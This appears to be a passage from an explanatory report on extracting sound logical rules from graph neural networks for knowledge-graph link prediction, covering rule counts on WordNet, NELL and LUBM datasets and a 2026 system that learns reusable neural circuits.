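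Mean networks allow a longer search because their sound rules are simple. For the WordNet datasets, Morris and Horrocks checked all 11 × 2¹⁵ = 360,448 possible rules, each combining one of eleven conclusions with any selection from fifteen conditions. The longest sound rules had eight conditions. For FB237v1, they stopped at rules with one condition, so longer sound rules may exist.

A large number of sound rules can mean that a model predicts too many links. On NELLv1, 970 of the 980 candidate rules with one condition were sound for a monotonic model with a scoring function called NAM, as were 95% of those with two conditions. The model predicted nearly every link it was tested on, including all the true ones, but only 52% of its predictions were correct.

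Most of the two-condition rules in the 2024 experiments are probably sound one-condition rules with an unnecessary condition added. That would explain why the monotonic networks trained on WordNet data had roughly a hundred two-condition rules for each sound one-condition rule. On WN-hier, for example, the counts were 3,095 and 31.

In theory, the extraction can be complete. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that every monotonic network with sum or maximum aggregation is equivalent to a finite set of Datalog rules that a program can compute. Morris and colleagues extend this to maximum aggregation with any monotonic scoring function, and to sums with scoring functions such as RESCAL. The procedure lists all rules whose conditions branch out like a tree from x and from y, up to a fixed size, and keeps the sound ones. This size limit is far too large to reach in practice. For a two-layer network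 with eleven link types and 50 numbers per entity, like the ones Morris and colleagues trained on WN-hier, it allows a single rule to mention about 1.2 million entities. Their experiments only covered rules with up to two conditions, and they report how many rules are sound but not what share of the predictions these rules explain.

Some networks that use mean aggregation have no equivalent rule set, even in ordinary first-order logic. One such network predicts a label exactly when at least half of an entity's neighbours have it, and first-order logic can't express "at least half". Morris and Horrocks instead construct a sound rule for each prediction. The rule describes the entity's surroundings and limits the number of neighbours, as in "x is a parent and has exactly one child, who is a parent". The limit stops additional neighbours from diluting the mean, but because of it the rule seldom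 applies elsewhere.

On LUBM, these explanations had 25 conditions on average, and one that explained why a node is a department had 1,914. Using a simple sound rule wherever one applied reduced the average to 11. Simple rules explained all but 22 of about 1,990 correct predictions per network. This coverage is high partly because "everything is a publication" counts as the explanation for every correctly identified publication, and it excludes the network's false predictions.

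Graph rules without a certificate, such as Cavalcante and Rocha's, avoid these limits on what a rule can express. A network can also be designed for extraction from the start. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (November 2026) describes a system that learns small circuits from examples of relations and reuses them in later tasks. To decide whether one node can be reached from another in at most six steps, the system combined two circuits it had already learned, one for at most two steps and one for at most four. The researchers wrote out the resulting formula and proved that it is true exactly when the target relation holds. In exact arithmetic, the circuit is therefore correct on every finite graph in its stated domain.

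Training produced a correct circuit in 74 of 100 attempts at the main tasks and 22 of 40 attempts at auxiliary ones. Feeding counterexamples back into training made some tasks easier. For reversing the direction of links, it raised the success rate from five in ten to eight in ten.
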